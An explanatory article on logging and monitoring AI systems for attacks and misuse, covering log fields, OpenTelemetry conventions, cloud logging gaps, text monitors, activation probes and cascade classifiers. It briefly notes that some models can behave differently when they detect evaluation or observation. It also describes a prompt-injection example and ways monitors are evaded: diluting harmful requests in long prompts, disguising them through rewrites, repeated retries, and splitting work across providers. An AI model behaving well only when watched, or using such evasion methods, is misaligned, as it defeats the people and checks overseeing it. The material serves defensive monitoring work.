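# Monitoring and logging the use of AI systems to detect attacks and misuse

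## What it means to monitor an AI system in use

Monitoring an AI system in use means recording what people and programs ask of it, what it does and what it returns, and searching those records for signs of attack or harmful use. The practice grew out of ordinary computer security, where operators watch their logs for failed logins and unusual network traffic. With language models, the programs behind chatbots and AI agents, the evidence is more often a passage of text, and whether the text is harmful can depend on who wrote it and why. The evidence is also scattered, because several organisations are usually involved between a user and a model, and each holds a different part of it.

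### The path of one request

Suppose a customer asks the chat assistant on a hotel-booking website for a quiet hotel in Lisbon. The company that runs the website is called the deployer because it uses somebody else's model in its own product. Its application adds material that the customer never sees, such as standing instructions, the earlier conversation and the text of hotel pages it has just fetched. It then sends the request and the added material, together called the prompt, to the provider, the organisation that serves the model to others (usually the model's developer or a cloud company). The provider runs the model and returns a response. If the assistant is an agent, meaning that it can act as well as write, the response may be an instruction to use a tool, such as the booking system. The deployer's application typically carries out that step, adds the result to the conversation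 and sends everything to the provider again, so a single sentence from the customer can lead to a dozen exchanges with the provider.

The customer sees only the messages on the screen, while the deployer also sees the customer's account and payment details, the full prompt, and every action its tools take. The deployer cannot see other companies' traffic, so it cannot tell if the same person tried the same trick on five other websites last week.

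The provider has that wider view, but it often cannot tell one customer from another because all of the website's traffic arrives under the website's own account. OpenAI's *Safety best practices*, a guide for companies that build on its models, therefore recommends, but does not require, sending a "safety identifier" with each request. This is a user name or e-mail address that the deployer has scrambled by hashing, so that OpenAI can recognise a returning user without learning who it is. Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers* describes the same arrangement for requests that the hosting company passes on to Anthropic and Meta. Even with an identifier, the provider cannot see what happens to a response after it is delivered, such as whether anyone sends an e-mail that the model drafted.

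A provider can process prompts and responses without keeping them. By default, OpenAI stores prompts, responses and the results of its automated checks in "abuse monitoring logs" for up to 30 days. Some business customers have zero data retention, an agreement that the provider keeps no copy of their prompts and responses. *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes an arrangement OpenAI has been testing for these customers, in which the customer holds the text and automated systems examine related requests together, but OpenAI's staff receive only the category and severity of an alert.

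When a cloud company provides a model, the model's developer may be unable to see how people use it there, even though the developer knows the model best. Microsoft serves OpenAI's models from its own data centres and does not make customers' prompts available to OpenAI. Microsoft's own employees review suspicious samples where automated review is not enough. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* describes a similar rule for Amazon's cloud, under which AWS stores and processes any traffic it retains and does not share it with the model's developer.

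### Attacks and misuse

An attack is an attempt to make an AI system act against the interests of its operator or user, or to steal from it. Suppose the owner of a hotel page hides white text on a white background, telling any AI assistant that reads it to send the customer's card details to an outside address. A booking assistant fetches the page while searching for hotels and obeys. This attack is called prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material that an AI system reads so that the system acts for the attacker. The customer is the victim and did nothing wrong.

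Misuse means using a working AI system for a purpose that its provider or deployer forbids. For example, a customer asks an assistant to write two hundred messages that pose as a hotel and ask guests to "confirm" their card numbers. The model is writing text, as it was built to do, and nobody has broken into the system.

The distinction between attack and misuse determines where to look for evidence and whom to act against. In the injection case, the customer's message is innocent. The evidence is in the fetched page and the tool call that follows it, and suspending the account would punish the victim. In the phishing case, the evidence is the customer's request, and suspending the account would stop the phisher. A jailbreak, in which a user tricks a model into dropping its safeguards, is both, because the user attacks the system in order to misuse it.

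The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has split its own work along roughly this line. In its slides for a May 2026 workshop, *AI Incident Management*, it announced one workstream on responding to attacks on AI and another on misuse and malfunction. Malfunction matters here because an agent can do damage without a human culprit. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), guidance from NIST and two US security agencies, NSA and CISA, covers significant actions that neither the operator nor an adversary told the agent to take ("super intelligence" is the term these agencies now use for AI). If an agent posts card details to an outside address, the final log entry is the same whether a hidden instruction or the agent's own error caused it, so an investigator can only determine the cause from earlier entries.

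### Logging, monitoring and response

The term "monitoring" often covers logging, monitoring in the narrow sense, and response, though each can exist without the others. Logging produces an event log, a time-ordered record of what the system received, did and returned. Monitoring in the narrow sense uses a monitor, a program that reads requests, responses or logs and scores them for signs of attack or misuse. Response is what the organisation does about a score, such as blocking a reply, asking a person to review the activity, or suspending an account.

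If a company logs every request but doesn't score any for signs of attack or misuse, it will have good evidence after an incident but no warning beforehand. Under zero data retention, a provider can still score each request as it arrives without keeping any of the text. Scoring only protects people if someone responds to the scores.

All three appear in OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, which describes the safeguards around the company's models with the strongest hacking abilities. Automated systems watch the traffic for signs of suspicious activity, and when these pass set thresholds, OpenAI may temporarily withdraw access to those models. If the deployer has sent a safety identifier for each user, OpenAI can suspend a single user, after warnings and a human review. Otherwise, it may cut off the whole organisation, including innocent customers. OpenAI also acknowledges that the checks will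 occasionally flag legitimate security research.

### Thresholds and errors

That concession applies to every monitor, and four terms make it possible to discuss it precisely. Suppose a monitor gives each request a score between 0 and 1. The threshold is the score at which the operator starts to treat a request as suspect; the monitor flags everything at or above it. Now suppose 1,000 requests arrive, 100 of them harmful, with the threshold at 0.5:

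| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Harmful requests | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless requests | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| All requests | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

- **Recall** is the share of harmful cases that the monitor flags: 80 out of 100, or 80%.
- **False positive rate** is the share of harmless cases that it flags: 45 out of 900, or 5%.
- **Precision** is the share of flagged cases that are in fact harmful: 80 out of 125, or 64%.

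Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. At 0.9, the same monitor might flag 60 of the harmful requests and 9 of the harmless ones. Recall drops to 60% and the false positive rate to 1%, while precision rises to 87%, since 60 of the 69 flags are correct. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm missed cases and false alarms each cause. Precision also depends on how common misuse is, and falls steeply when misuse is rare.

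An operator can measure precision more easily than recall. Reviewers can calculate precision by reading all 125 flagged requests. To calculate recall, they would also have to find the 20 harmful requests that the monitor missed, which are not in the list of alerts. An operator who claims high recall therefore needs a set of cases labelled independently of the monitor.

### Why tests before release are not enough

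Developers commonly test a model before release, but they cannot find and fix every problem then. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, NIST AI 800-4, March 2026) gives several reasons. Testers work in controlled settings that cannot reproduce the variety of real use. A model can answer the same input differently each time, so one good answer in a test does not guarantee the next. Some models can detect that they are being evaluated and may behave differently when they are not. A deployed system also includes servers, tools, classifiers and users, each of which adds places to attack.

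The argument is even stronger for security, because an attacker chooses the input after seeing the system. No test before release could have included the hidden text that a hotel owner writes a year later. NIST (2026) has since announced a mathematical proof that extends the logic behind Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems to AI, and it presents the proof as support for a security model of continuous monitoring and updating.

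NIST AI 800-4 surveys what practitioners and researchers find difficult about monitoring AI systems. NIST began with 23 papers and a draft list of monitoring categories, then held three online workshops in April and May 2025: one for 33 federal specialists, one for 26 outside experts, and one with 157 attendees. It then followed citations and attendees' suggestions to expand the literature to 87 papers, with a cutoff of June 2025. Two reviewers sorted the workshop remarks by theme, and the team sorted excerpts from the papers into the same themes. This method is good for finding the problems people notice, but it cannot measure how often monitoring fails. The material is also older than a reader would expect from the publication date.

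The survey distinguishes six kinds of monitoring, each with a guiding question:

- functionality: does the system continue to work as intended?
- operational: does the service stay consistent across its infrastructure?
- human factors: is the system transparent to people, and is its output of high quality?
- security: is the system secure against attacks and misuse?
- compliance: does it adhere to laws, regulations and directives?
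- large-scale impacts: does it promote human flourishing?

Security monitoring covers both attacks and misuse. It made up a larger share of the literature than of the workshop discussion. The survey lists only one difficulty as specific to security monitoring, which is detecting a system that behaves well only when it is observed, but much of what a security team needs to know appears under other headings. The survey classes fragmented logging as an operational problem and users' violations of the terms of service as a compliance problem. One attendee said that many organisations do not monitor for such violations.

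### The gaps NIST found

Attendees saw no trusted guidelines or standards for monitoring methods and tools. They were often unsure what to measure, whether anyone had assessed the commercial tools, and what to do when a monitor found an anomaly. A deployer that buys models from three providers now has to reconcile three sets of alerts, and one attendee asked for a common layer that would let security monitoring work the same way across providers.

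A more mechanical problem is that logs are split across systems. In the booking example, the website's server holds the customer's message, the provider holds the model's response, and the booking system holds the record of the purchase. An investigator has to join these entries in the right order to understand what happened. Agents make this harder. Rao and colleagues, citing earlier work, note that when many agents run on separate machines, communication delays make it impossible to record the state of all of them at one instant.

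The survey also describes information sharing as immature. A developer does not know how people use its model unless a deployer monitors that use and reports back. Deployers have few incentives to report. Their activity logs may contain personal data that they cannot legally share without consent, and their privacy commitments to business customers may also forbid sharing. Attendees did not know where to report a model's bad behaviour, as opposed to an ordinary software flaw. Public databases of AI incidents exist, but each applies its own criteria.

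These gaps remained open in late 2026. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a 2 November bulletin on a workshop with more than 400 participants, still lists evidence collection, incident information sharing, and the division of responsibility among developers, deployers and users as future work. Shared vocabulary is further along, with NIST (2026) releasing a draft taxonomy of attacks on AI systems a week later, focused on agents and open for comment until 18 December.

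The standards bodies ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, in 2023. It is meant for any organisation that provides or uses AI products, and the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024) adopts its text without changes. As a management system standard, ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for how an organisation runs its policies, objectives and processes, but does not set a minimum recall for monitors.

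## What a log of AI use records

A furniture shop runs a support assistant on its website. The assistant can search the shop's help pages and look up orders, and it uses a model that the shop rents from a provider. One afternoon a customer asks where order 7731 is and whether she can still return it. The shop's application writes six records, each marked with the session identifier s-4471:

| | Time | Event | Metadata | Full text |
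|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14:02:07 | Message received | Customer c-1029, network address | Asks where order 7731 is and about returning it |
| 2 | 14:02:08 | Document retrieved | Returns policy, version 12, relevance 0.91 | Customers may return goods within 30 days of delivery |
| 3 | 14:02:08 | Model called | Model and version; 1,840 tokens in, 32 out; stopped to use a tool | The whole prompt, and a request to look up order 7731 |
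| 4 | 14:02:10 | Tool called | Order lookup, call t-1, succeeded | Order 7731; delivered 21 November |
| 5 | 14:02:10 | Model called | Same model; 1,960 tokens in, 58 out; finished normally | The whole prompt again, and a reply giving 21 December as the last day for returns |
| 6 | 14:02:12 | Monitor verdict | Monitor version 3, score 0.03, threshold 0.5, reply allowed | None |

Tokens are the word fragments that models read and write, and providers count usage in them. The session identifier lets an investigator find these six entries among the thousands that the shop's servers write that afternoon. The call number t-1 links the model's request in record 3 to the lookup in record 4, which matters when a model makes several lookup requests at once. Providers also put an identifier on each response. If the shop saves it, the shop and the provider can each find the same call in their own logs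 without exchanging the text.

### The fields and the questions they answer

To find out who made a request, an investigator needs the customer's account, the key that the application used to log in to the provider, and the network address, though none of these proves which person made it. The key identifies only the application, so the investigator needs the account to tell customers apart. If a thief copies the key and uses it from elsewhere, only the address will look wrong in the records.

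The time on each record shows what happened first. If text hidden in a help page made the assistant look up an order, the assistant must have retrieved the page before the lookup. Records 2 and 4 are two seconds apart, but clocks on separate machines can differ by more than the time between two of an agent's steps. A good record therefore also includes which earlier step triggered the one it describes.

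An investigator can use the model's name and exact version to work out which other sessions the same fault could have affected, and whether the shop has since replaced the model. The shop's standing instructions need a version number too, because the shop may rewrite them every week without changing the model.

A log of the incoming text records what the model read and where each piece came from. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) lists four routes for an injected instruction: the user's message, a retrieved document, the assistant's stored memory and the output of a tool. The prompt combines all of these, so the application has to label each piece with its origin before joining them. It should also save the characters exactly as they arrived, because attackers sometimes disguise instructions with unusual Unicode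 characters that a cleaned-up copy would lose.

For each retrieved document, the investigator needs to know whether it could have caused the behaviour and whether the customer was allowed to see it. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang point out that a search can return someone else's private document even when the model itself is safe. To investigate the cause, the shop needs the document's version number and an archived copy of that version as well as its name, because the owner may edit the document after the attack.

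Tool records show what the system did rather than what it wrote. They should include the tool's name, its arguments (here the order number), the result and the permissions the tool ran with. Permissions matter because text that is harmless in an isolated chatbot can be dangerous in an agent that can write to a database. The model's request and the lookup need separate records, since the application can refuse the request or the lookup can fail. If record 4 showed a failed lookup and the reply still gave a delivery date, the investigator would know that the model had made the date up.

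The outgoing text shows what reached the customer, and so what information may have leaked. A filter can cut or replace the model's draft before delivery, so if the shop saves only the draft, it may report a leak that never happened.

An investigator can learn from the monitor's score whether the shop had a warning. The record has to include the monitor's version and the threshold in use at the time, because a score of 0.45 from one version may correspond to 0.7 from the next.

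Finally, the record should give the decision (allowed, blocked, replaced or passed to an employee) and the rule or person responsible for it. The log should cover refused requests as fully as the others. Someone looking for a wording that gets past the safeguards will often fail several times first, and those failures are good evidence that the eventual success was deliberate. When the model itself refuses, its refusal is ordinary text, so a search for blocked replies won't find it unless the application marks it.

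### Metadata alone or the full text

Many companies keep only the metadata. Suppose the customer had typed 7732, a stranger's order number, and the lookup tool had failed to check who owned the order. The metadata in record 4 would still show a single successful lookup, and only the full text would contain 7732.

Now suppose she looks up 400 order numbers in an hour. Metadata is enough to catch this, since an ordinary customer needs two or three lookups at most. AWS's *Monitor model invocation using CloudWatch Logs and Amazon S3*, the guide to logging on Amazon's Bedrock service, includes a sample query that ranks callers by the tokens they have used, without reading what they wrote. Metadata can reveal unusual volumes, hours, addresses and tools. It is nearly useless for detecting a single harmful request of normal size, because a phishing message and a genuine one can be equally long.

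Keeping the full text also lets the shop recheck old conversations. If it installs a better monitor in January, it can run that monitor on December's conversations. With metadata alone, it would have only the old monitor's scores.

The storage cost of full text is modest for a short chat. The two model calls in session s-4471 come to about 3,900 tokens, or 16 kilobytes at four characters per token, against perhaps 3 kilobytes of metadata for all six records. Agents are much more expensive to log because the application sends the whole conversation again at every step. An agent that takes 50 steps and adds 2,000 tokens at each one sends

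2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 50) = 2,550,000 tokens,

which is about 10 megabytes, although only 100,000 of those tokens are new. Storing each passage once and pointing to it afterwards would cut the volume about 25-fold.

Privacy is probably the harder problem. Customers type home addresses and card numbers into chat boxes even when no one asks. Holloran (2026) warns in *Tracing LLM Calls with OpenTelemetry*, a software developer's guide, that the outside vendor storing a company's performance records probably has looser access controls than the company's own database. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang count an employee with access to the logs among the possible attackers. Logging full text therefore adds to the work of protecting the log and deciding how long to keep it.

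The application can partly avoid this problem by working out the important fact while it has the text and saving only the answer. A metadata field in record 4 reading "order belongs to this customer: no" would have exposed the lookup of order 7732 without storing any of the conversation. This works only for dangers the shop has thought of in advance.

### The OpenTelemetry conventions

If every application names its fields differently, an investigator has to translate between them before searching. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, sets common formats for the records that software produces about its own activity. Its basic record is the span, which describes one operation with a start and an end, and a trace joins related spans into a tree. OpenTelemetry's May 2026 post *Inside the LLM Call* shows the tree for an AI agent, in which one span covers the whole task and each model call and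 tool call has its own span beneath it. In the shop's session, records 3, 4 and 5 would sit under a single agent span.

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* lists the field names for these spans. For a model call, the April 2026 text requires only the kind of operation and the provider in every case. It requires the conversation identifier and the requested model where they are available, and recommends token counts, the reason the model stopped and the name of the model that answered. Prompts, replies, standing instructions, retrieved documents, tool arguments and tool results are opt-in, so a record can fully comply with the conventions without including what the user asked.

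OpenTelemetry leaves the text out by default because it is sensitive and often large, and because a company may want different people to have access to customers' words than to performance data. An operator can instead put the text in the spans themselves, which OpenTelemetry considers best suited to cases such as testing before release. For production systems with sensitive data or heavy traffic, it recommends keeping the text in a separate store with its own access controls and putting a reference to it in the span. That would suit the furniture shop, though the April version of the conventions still listed a common format for the reference as future work.

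Even an operator that opts in may get a less complete log than it expected. The recommended minimum record of a retrieved document is an identifier and a relevance score, which don't show what the document said when it was retrieved. Tools often run in the application's own code, which automatic recording may not cover, so developers may have to add those spans by hand. An application that manages its own conversation history may also have to add the conversation identifier, without which a session spread across several traces is hard to reassemble.

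The conventions serve performance and cost work as much as security, and their fields reflect this. OpenTelemetry's attribute list, *Gen AI*, has fields for the agent, its version, the conversation and the tool call, but none for the customer's account or for a decision to allow or refuse. The shop would have to add these from elsewhere. A monitor's score could go in the evaluation fields, which hold a name, a number, a label and an explanation, although the examples given there concern the quality of answers, such as their relevance. The label is useful because a score of 1 can mean a good result in one evaluator and a bad one in another.

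Sampling is another practice that comes from performance monitoring. A team measuring how fast its assistant responds can keep one trace in a hundred, but a security team that did the same could lose the only trace of an attack. OpenTelemetry recommends that any function for uploading the text of a conversation run even when the trace is not sampled, so the conversation can still be kept.

The conventions are also unfinished. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that the project moved them to a separate repository in June 2026 and that they had no official release by 21 August. In December, Holloran found everything in the repository still marked "Development", which means that names can change, and some already have. For example, the provider field changed from `gen_ai.system` to `gen_ai.provider.name`. OpenTelemetry asked existing recording tools not to switch to newer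 names by default, so a company may have both old and new names in its logs, and a search for one will silently miss records that use the other.

Providers can use the same name for different counts. OpenAI's count of input tokens includes cached text, which the provider stored from an earlier call for reuse. Anthropic's `input_tokens` excludes cached text, which is reported separately. For a 10,000-token prompt with 9,000 tokens read from the cache, OpenAI reports 10,000 and Anthropic reports 1,000. An alarm for sudden jumps in usage would be ten times less sensitive to such prompts when they go to Anthropic. The conventions call for the total including cached tokens, so Holloran recommends converting the figures before logging them.

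Companies are adopting the format despite its unresolved issues. Coding assistants such as VS Code Copilot, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code can export OpenTelemetry data, so an employer can log its programmers' use of them. Smith (2026) reported in *Claude Platform Now Sends Agent Traces Straight to Your Observability Stack* that in October 2026 Anthropic began a public beta of trace export for applications and agents built on its Claude platform.

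### What the cloud services log

A company that rents its model from a large cloud service can also have the service keep a log. This log is separate from any records the service keeps to police abuse, which the customer usually can't read. Amazon, Microsoft and Google's cloud services don't give customers a log of prompts and responses by default.

On Amazon Bedrock, the log is off by default. Once a customer switches it on, it records the full request and response for supported calls in one account and one region. Each record also has the time, the model, a request number, token counts and the identity that the calling program used to log in. AWS fills in every field except an optional set of labels supplied by the caller. The furniture shop's log will therefore identify the shop's server, but not customer c-1029 or session s-4471 unless the shop attaches them as labels. The record format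 has no field for a network address.

The Bedrock log has two gaps. It captures calls made through one access point, `bedrock-runtime`, but not the same kinds of call made through another, `bedrock-mantle`. Each record also holds only up to 100 kilobytes of text. Longer text goes to Amazon's file storage, S3, if the customer has set up a place for it. The 50-step agent described earlier would pass that limit at about its thirteenth step, and without that storage the customer would not have the later prompts in full.

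Azure OpenAI, Microsoft's service, is more confusing. Microsoft lists four kinds of log for it, including one called "Request and Response Logs", but the service's own logging leaves out inputs and outputs, according to *Azure OpenAI Integration*, a guide from Elastic, which makes log-search software. To get the text, a customer has to route its traffic through a gateway, Azure API Management, and change a setting there. The gateway then records token use and the model's name, with the messages themselves as a further option. The gateway can only record calls that pass through it, so if one of the shop's developers keeps a key that works directly with the model, calls made with that key won't be in the gateway's log.

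Google's platform, formerly called Vertex AI, can save requests and responses to a database table once the customer configures it. Google Cloud supports this for its own Gemini models and for Anthropic's Claude. It calls the saved records "samples", and the customer sets the sampling rate, as the code in Google Cloud's *Log and share requests and responses* shows. If the shop chose 10% and the platform picked each call independently, the log would contain both model calls from session s-4471 1% of the time and neither 81% of the time. The rate should be 100% for detecting attacks. The platform can also save a copy in OpenTelemetry's format, but this is off by default, according to Google Cloud's *Configuration for logging request-response to a BigQuery*.

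Google can also share these logs with the developers of certain advanced models, to help customers meet their obligations to those developers.

### Activity that never reaches the log

Even a complete log covers only the traffic that passes through the systems of whoever keeps it. Anyone can download an open-weight model, whose developer has published its parameters, and run it on their own machine, so the developer receives no prompts. A company that runs such a model for its staff can still log its use, and the OpenTelemetry conventions allow for models that run inside the application itself, but someone who wants the model for fraud will leave logging off.

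Staff can also use AI in ways their employer's log doesn't record, without meaning any harm. Suppose an employee of the furniture shop pastes a customer list into a personal chatbot account to tidy up the addresses. If she does this on the office network, the shop's network records may show a connection to the chatbot's website, but encryption normally hides the text. If she uses her own phone and mobile connection, the shop has no record. The chatbot's provider may have the text, but it knows her as a private customer and has no reason to connect her with the shop.

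A careful fraudster can divide the work among providers. He might ask one company's model to build a copy of the furniture shop's website, a second to write delivery notices, and a third to translate his victims' replies. Each provider records a request that an honest shopkeeper could have made. Even if the providers compared logs, they would have no common field to join them on, because the session identifiers come from different applications and the accounts may be in different names.

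## Scoring each request and response for misuse

A provider that wants to stop harmful replies has to judge every request almost at once. It can have a second language model read the text, or it can use a far smaller program that reads the internal states of the model answering the request. Google and Anthropic have both combined the two in a cascade, in which the small program scores every request and the language model checks only some of them.

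### A second language model that reads the text

Suppose a programmer asks a coding assistant, "Which of these servers still run the old login software?" To check the request with a text monitor, the provider copies the conversation into a new prompt, adds a written policy on hacking, and asks another model to rate the harm from 0 to 100. A program then extracts the number and compares it with the threshold for an alert. The provider can change the policy by editing a paragraph, and can also ask the model for a one-sentence explanation to help whoever reviews the alert.

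Alternatively, a provider can train a model specifically for this job. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes how Anthropic did this. Its researchers wrote a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content (the "constitution"), used it to generate artificial training examples, and trained one classifier on prompts and another on replies. When the list changes, they can generate new examples.

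Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that this pair increased the computation needed by 23% and refused 0.38% of real traffic. They also found a weakness in judging prompts and replies separately. A user can scatter a request through a long prompt so that no passage looks harmful, or obtain a reply in coded language that looks innocent without the prompt. Anthropic therefore built an exchange classifier, which reads the reply together with the prompt while the model is still writing.

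Anthropic paid testers to attack both versions with eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A failure counted as serious if one attack method got answers to more than five of the questions, each with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. The older pair had 13 serious failures in 695,000 queries, and the exchange classifier had 2 in 226,000. At the older pair's rate, 226,000 queries would have produced about four, so the evidence for the improvement is weak. The exchange classifier also cost 50% more to run.

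The model that scores a conversation can be the same one that wrote the replies. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic's Claude rates its own conversations. After each reply, the system adds a short instruction, and Claude returns the kind of harm involved, a priority for human review, whether it refused, and a one-sentence reason. This takes little extra compute because the model has already processed the conversation.

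At a 1% false positive rate, self-assessment on Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger text monitor flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones. These figures measure agreement between the two monitors, so they don't account for harmful conversations that both missed. A user who misleads the model during a conversation may also skew its rating. The model gives the rating after it replies, so self-assessment suits later review better than blocking. Even so, Anthropic has used it since June 2026 to find large-scale misuse that its other methods had missed.

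### A probe that reads the model's internal states

As a language model processes a token, each of its layers produces several thousand numbers, called activations, and passes them to the next layer. An activation probe is a small classifier that takes these numbers as input instead of the text. To build one, a provider runs labelled harmful and harmless conversations through the model, saves the activations from one or more layers, and fits weights that give the harmful conversations higher scores.

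The simplest design is the linear probe. For a request S with n tokens, it computes

f(S) = (w·x₁ + w·x₂ + … + w·xₙ) / n,

where xⱼ is the list of activations at token j, and w is a list of learned weights of the same length. The product w·xⱼ multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results. Each token therefore gets one number, and the probe averages these numbers over the request. It then adds a learned constant b and converts the result into a score between 0 and 1:

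p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = f(S) + b.

If the programmer's question had only four tokens, with products of −0.6, 0.2, 1.2 and 0.8, the average product would be 0.4. If b were −0.8, z would be −0.4 and the score p would be 0.40.

The model already computes its activations, so the probe adds very little computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on all layers of Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight Google model, needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Running the much smaller Gemma 3 4B as a text monitor would take about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 20,000 times as many.

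The provider still has to connect the probe to the software that serves the model. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) describes a software library that offers two ways to do this. An inline probe can stop a response before the next token, but the response has to wait for the probe's score. A probe that runs alongside the model causes no delay, but the user may already have read the harmful text when the score arrives. With an inline probe, the operator also has to decide in advance whether the response continues unchecked or stops if the probe is too slow.

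Only someone who runs the model can read its activations. The furniture shop, which rents its model, could add a text monitor but not a probe. A probe is also trained on one particular model's activations, so the provider has to recheck it, and probably retrain it, whenever the model changes.

It can also be unclear what a probe has learned to detect. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) notes that a monitor can reach an AUC of 0.998 without identifying malicious content. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.998 is nearly perfect. A probe that detects the topic of passwords would score about this high on a test where every harmful example mentions passwords and no harmless one does.

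### Sending the doubtful cases to the language model

In a cascade, the operator sets two thresholds for the probe's score, τ₁ and τ₂:

- if p ≤ τ₁, the request passes as harmless;
- if τ₁ < p < τ₂, the language model decides;
- if p ≥ τ₂, the system flags the request.

The programmer's score of 0.40 falls between τ₁ (0.10) and τ₂ (0.95), so the system sends her conversation to the text monitor. Earlier in the conversation, she had pasted in her employer's list of servers and asked for help planning updates. The text monitor rates the harm at 12 out of 100, below its threshold of 50, so the assistant answers her question. The system would have skipped this second check if the probe had scored her request 0.03, and let it through, or 0.97, and flagged it even though she was doing her job.

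If the language model runs on 8% of requests, and these are of typical length, the cascade uses about 8% as much compute as running the language model on everything. But harmful requests that the probe scores at or below τ₁ never reach the language model. If these make up 5% of all harmful requests, the cascade's recall cannot exceed 95%.

### Google's probes for Gemini

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested these designs on requests for help with hacking. Their probes read a middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash and scored only users' messages, not the replies. Google has since drawn on this work to put misuse probes into its Gemini products.

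The linear probe failed on long prompts. The researchers hid short harmful requests among harmless computer code, in prompts close to Gemini's limit of about a million tokens, and the probe missed 99% of the requests. The probe averages the scores of all tokens, so a short harmful request barely changes the result. If 50 harmful tokens score 6 each and 900,000 harmless tokens score −2 each, the average is −1.9996, compared with −2 without the harmful request. An attention probe, which learns to give some tokens more weight than others, still missed 88%.

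A probe can avoid this dilution by using the highest-scoring token instead of the average. Google's MultiMax design does this with several sets of weights and adds up the results. However, every extra token is another chance for a false alarm, and a long prompt has hundreds of thousands of tokens. As a compromise, the design that the team selected for further tests slides a ten-token window along the prompt, takes a weighted average inside each window, and keeps the highest average. A harmful request usually fills at least one window, while a single stray token has less effect.

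| Monitor | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
|---|---:|---:|
| Linear probe (average of all tokens) | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| MultiMax probe (highest token) | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Selected probe (highest ten-token window) | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as text monitor | 6.1% | 0.7% |

The attention probe also worked when trained on long prompts, missing only 1.3% of long attacks, but this training cost 22 times as much. The team also tried about 2,500 designs using AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites and tests a program. One design, trained only on short prompts, missed 4.8% of the long attacks.

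Kramár and colleagues compared monitors across all their test sets using a weighted error rate in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counted ten times as much as a missed attack. The selected probe had an error rate of 2.64% and Flash 2.04%, but the probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run. A cascade that sent about 8% of cases to Flash had a lower error rate than either alone. The margins of error are wide enough that more data could change the ranking, as could a different weighting.

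The probes did much worse against disguised requests. The team had Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrite each harmful request to obscure its purpose, and checked that the rewritten version still drew a harmful reply. The selected probe missed 42% of these and Flash missed 21%. The rewriting model had one try per request and no feedback on whether the monitor had caught the rewrite, whereas a real attacker could keep trying. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attacks adapted to the monitor. They cite earlier arguments that this is extremely hard and may be impossible.

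### Anthropic's classifiers on real traffic

Cunningham and colleagues built a cascade with a different rule. A linear probe reads every layer of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and updates its score as the reply appears. A high score does not block the reply. Instead, it sends the exchange to a text monitor trained from a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and the system combines the two scores:

z = 0.55 × z(probe) + 0.45 × z(text monitor),

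where each z is a score before its conversion to the range from 0 to 1. If the probe gives 2 and the text monitor gives −3, the result is −0.25, or 0.44 after conversion. A confident text monitor can therefore overrule a nervous probe. The team kept the probe's score in the sum because the two monitors tend to make different mistakes. On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red teaming, they stopped more attacks together than either did alone.

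Each example used to train such a probe has one label for the whole exchange, but the probe has to score every token, and the opening of a harmful exchange is often harmless. If training treated every token alike, the probe would learn to give ordinary openings high scores for harm. Anthropic's method averages the scores over 16 tokens at a time and puts most weight on the stretch with the highest average, so the probe can rate the opening as harmless without a penalty.

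From 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, Anthropic ran the system in a shadow deployment, scoring real traffic without affecting the replies. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the text monitor, and the whole system would have refused 0.05% of queries. The paper compares this with 0.38% for the 2025 classifiers. It also lists 0.073% for its own rebuilt version of those classifiers and 0.036% for a cascade that used a small language model instead of the probe. Using the probe did not lower the refusal rate below that cascade's, but it reduced the computing power needed from 28% of what the rebuilt classifiers used to 3.5%.

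The 0.05% refusal rate includes correct refusals as well as mistaken ones. Nearly all traffic is presumably harmless, so the false positive rate can't be much higher than that. The figure gives no information about recall.

The only evidence on this comes from red teaming. Testers spent about 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts on the final system and found one serious failure. No method got the system to answer all eight questions in at least half the detail of an unprotected model. The earlier cascade, which lacked the probe, had five serious failures in 569,000 attempts. At that rate, 198,000 attempts would produce about 1.7 failures, so the final system may be no harder to break. Experts working outside the paid programme found methods that worked on every question against the earlier cascade, although they needed automated tools and a lot of effort. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional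 Classifiers* acknowledges that no AI system on the market has perfectly robust defences.

### Telling an attacker from a defender

Many people have honest reasons to ask a chatbot about weaknesses in computer systems, whereas few have an honest reason to ask for detailed help with a chemical weapon. A company has to find out which of its servers run faulty software before it can repair them, and an intruder wants the same list. A programmer who asks how to find those servers is doing routine maintenance if she works for their owner, but may be starting a break-in if she doesn't. Her request could be worded identically in both cases. The difference is whether she has permission, which the monitor usually can't check, and an intruder could also claim to have it.

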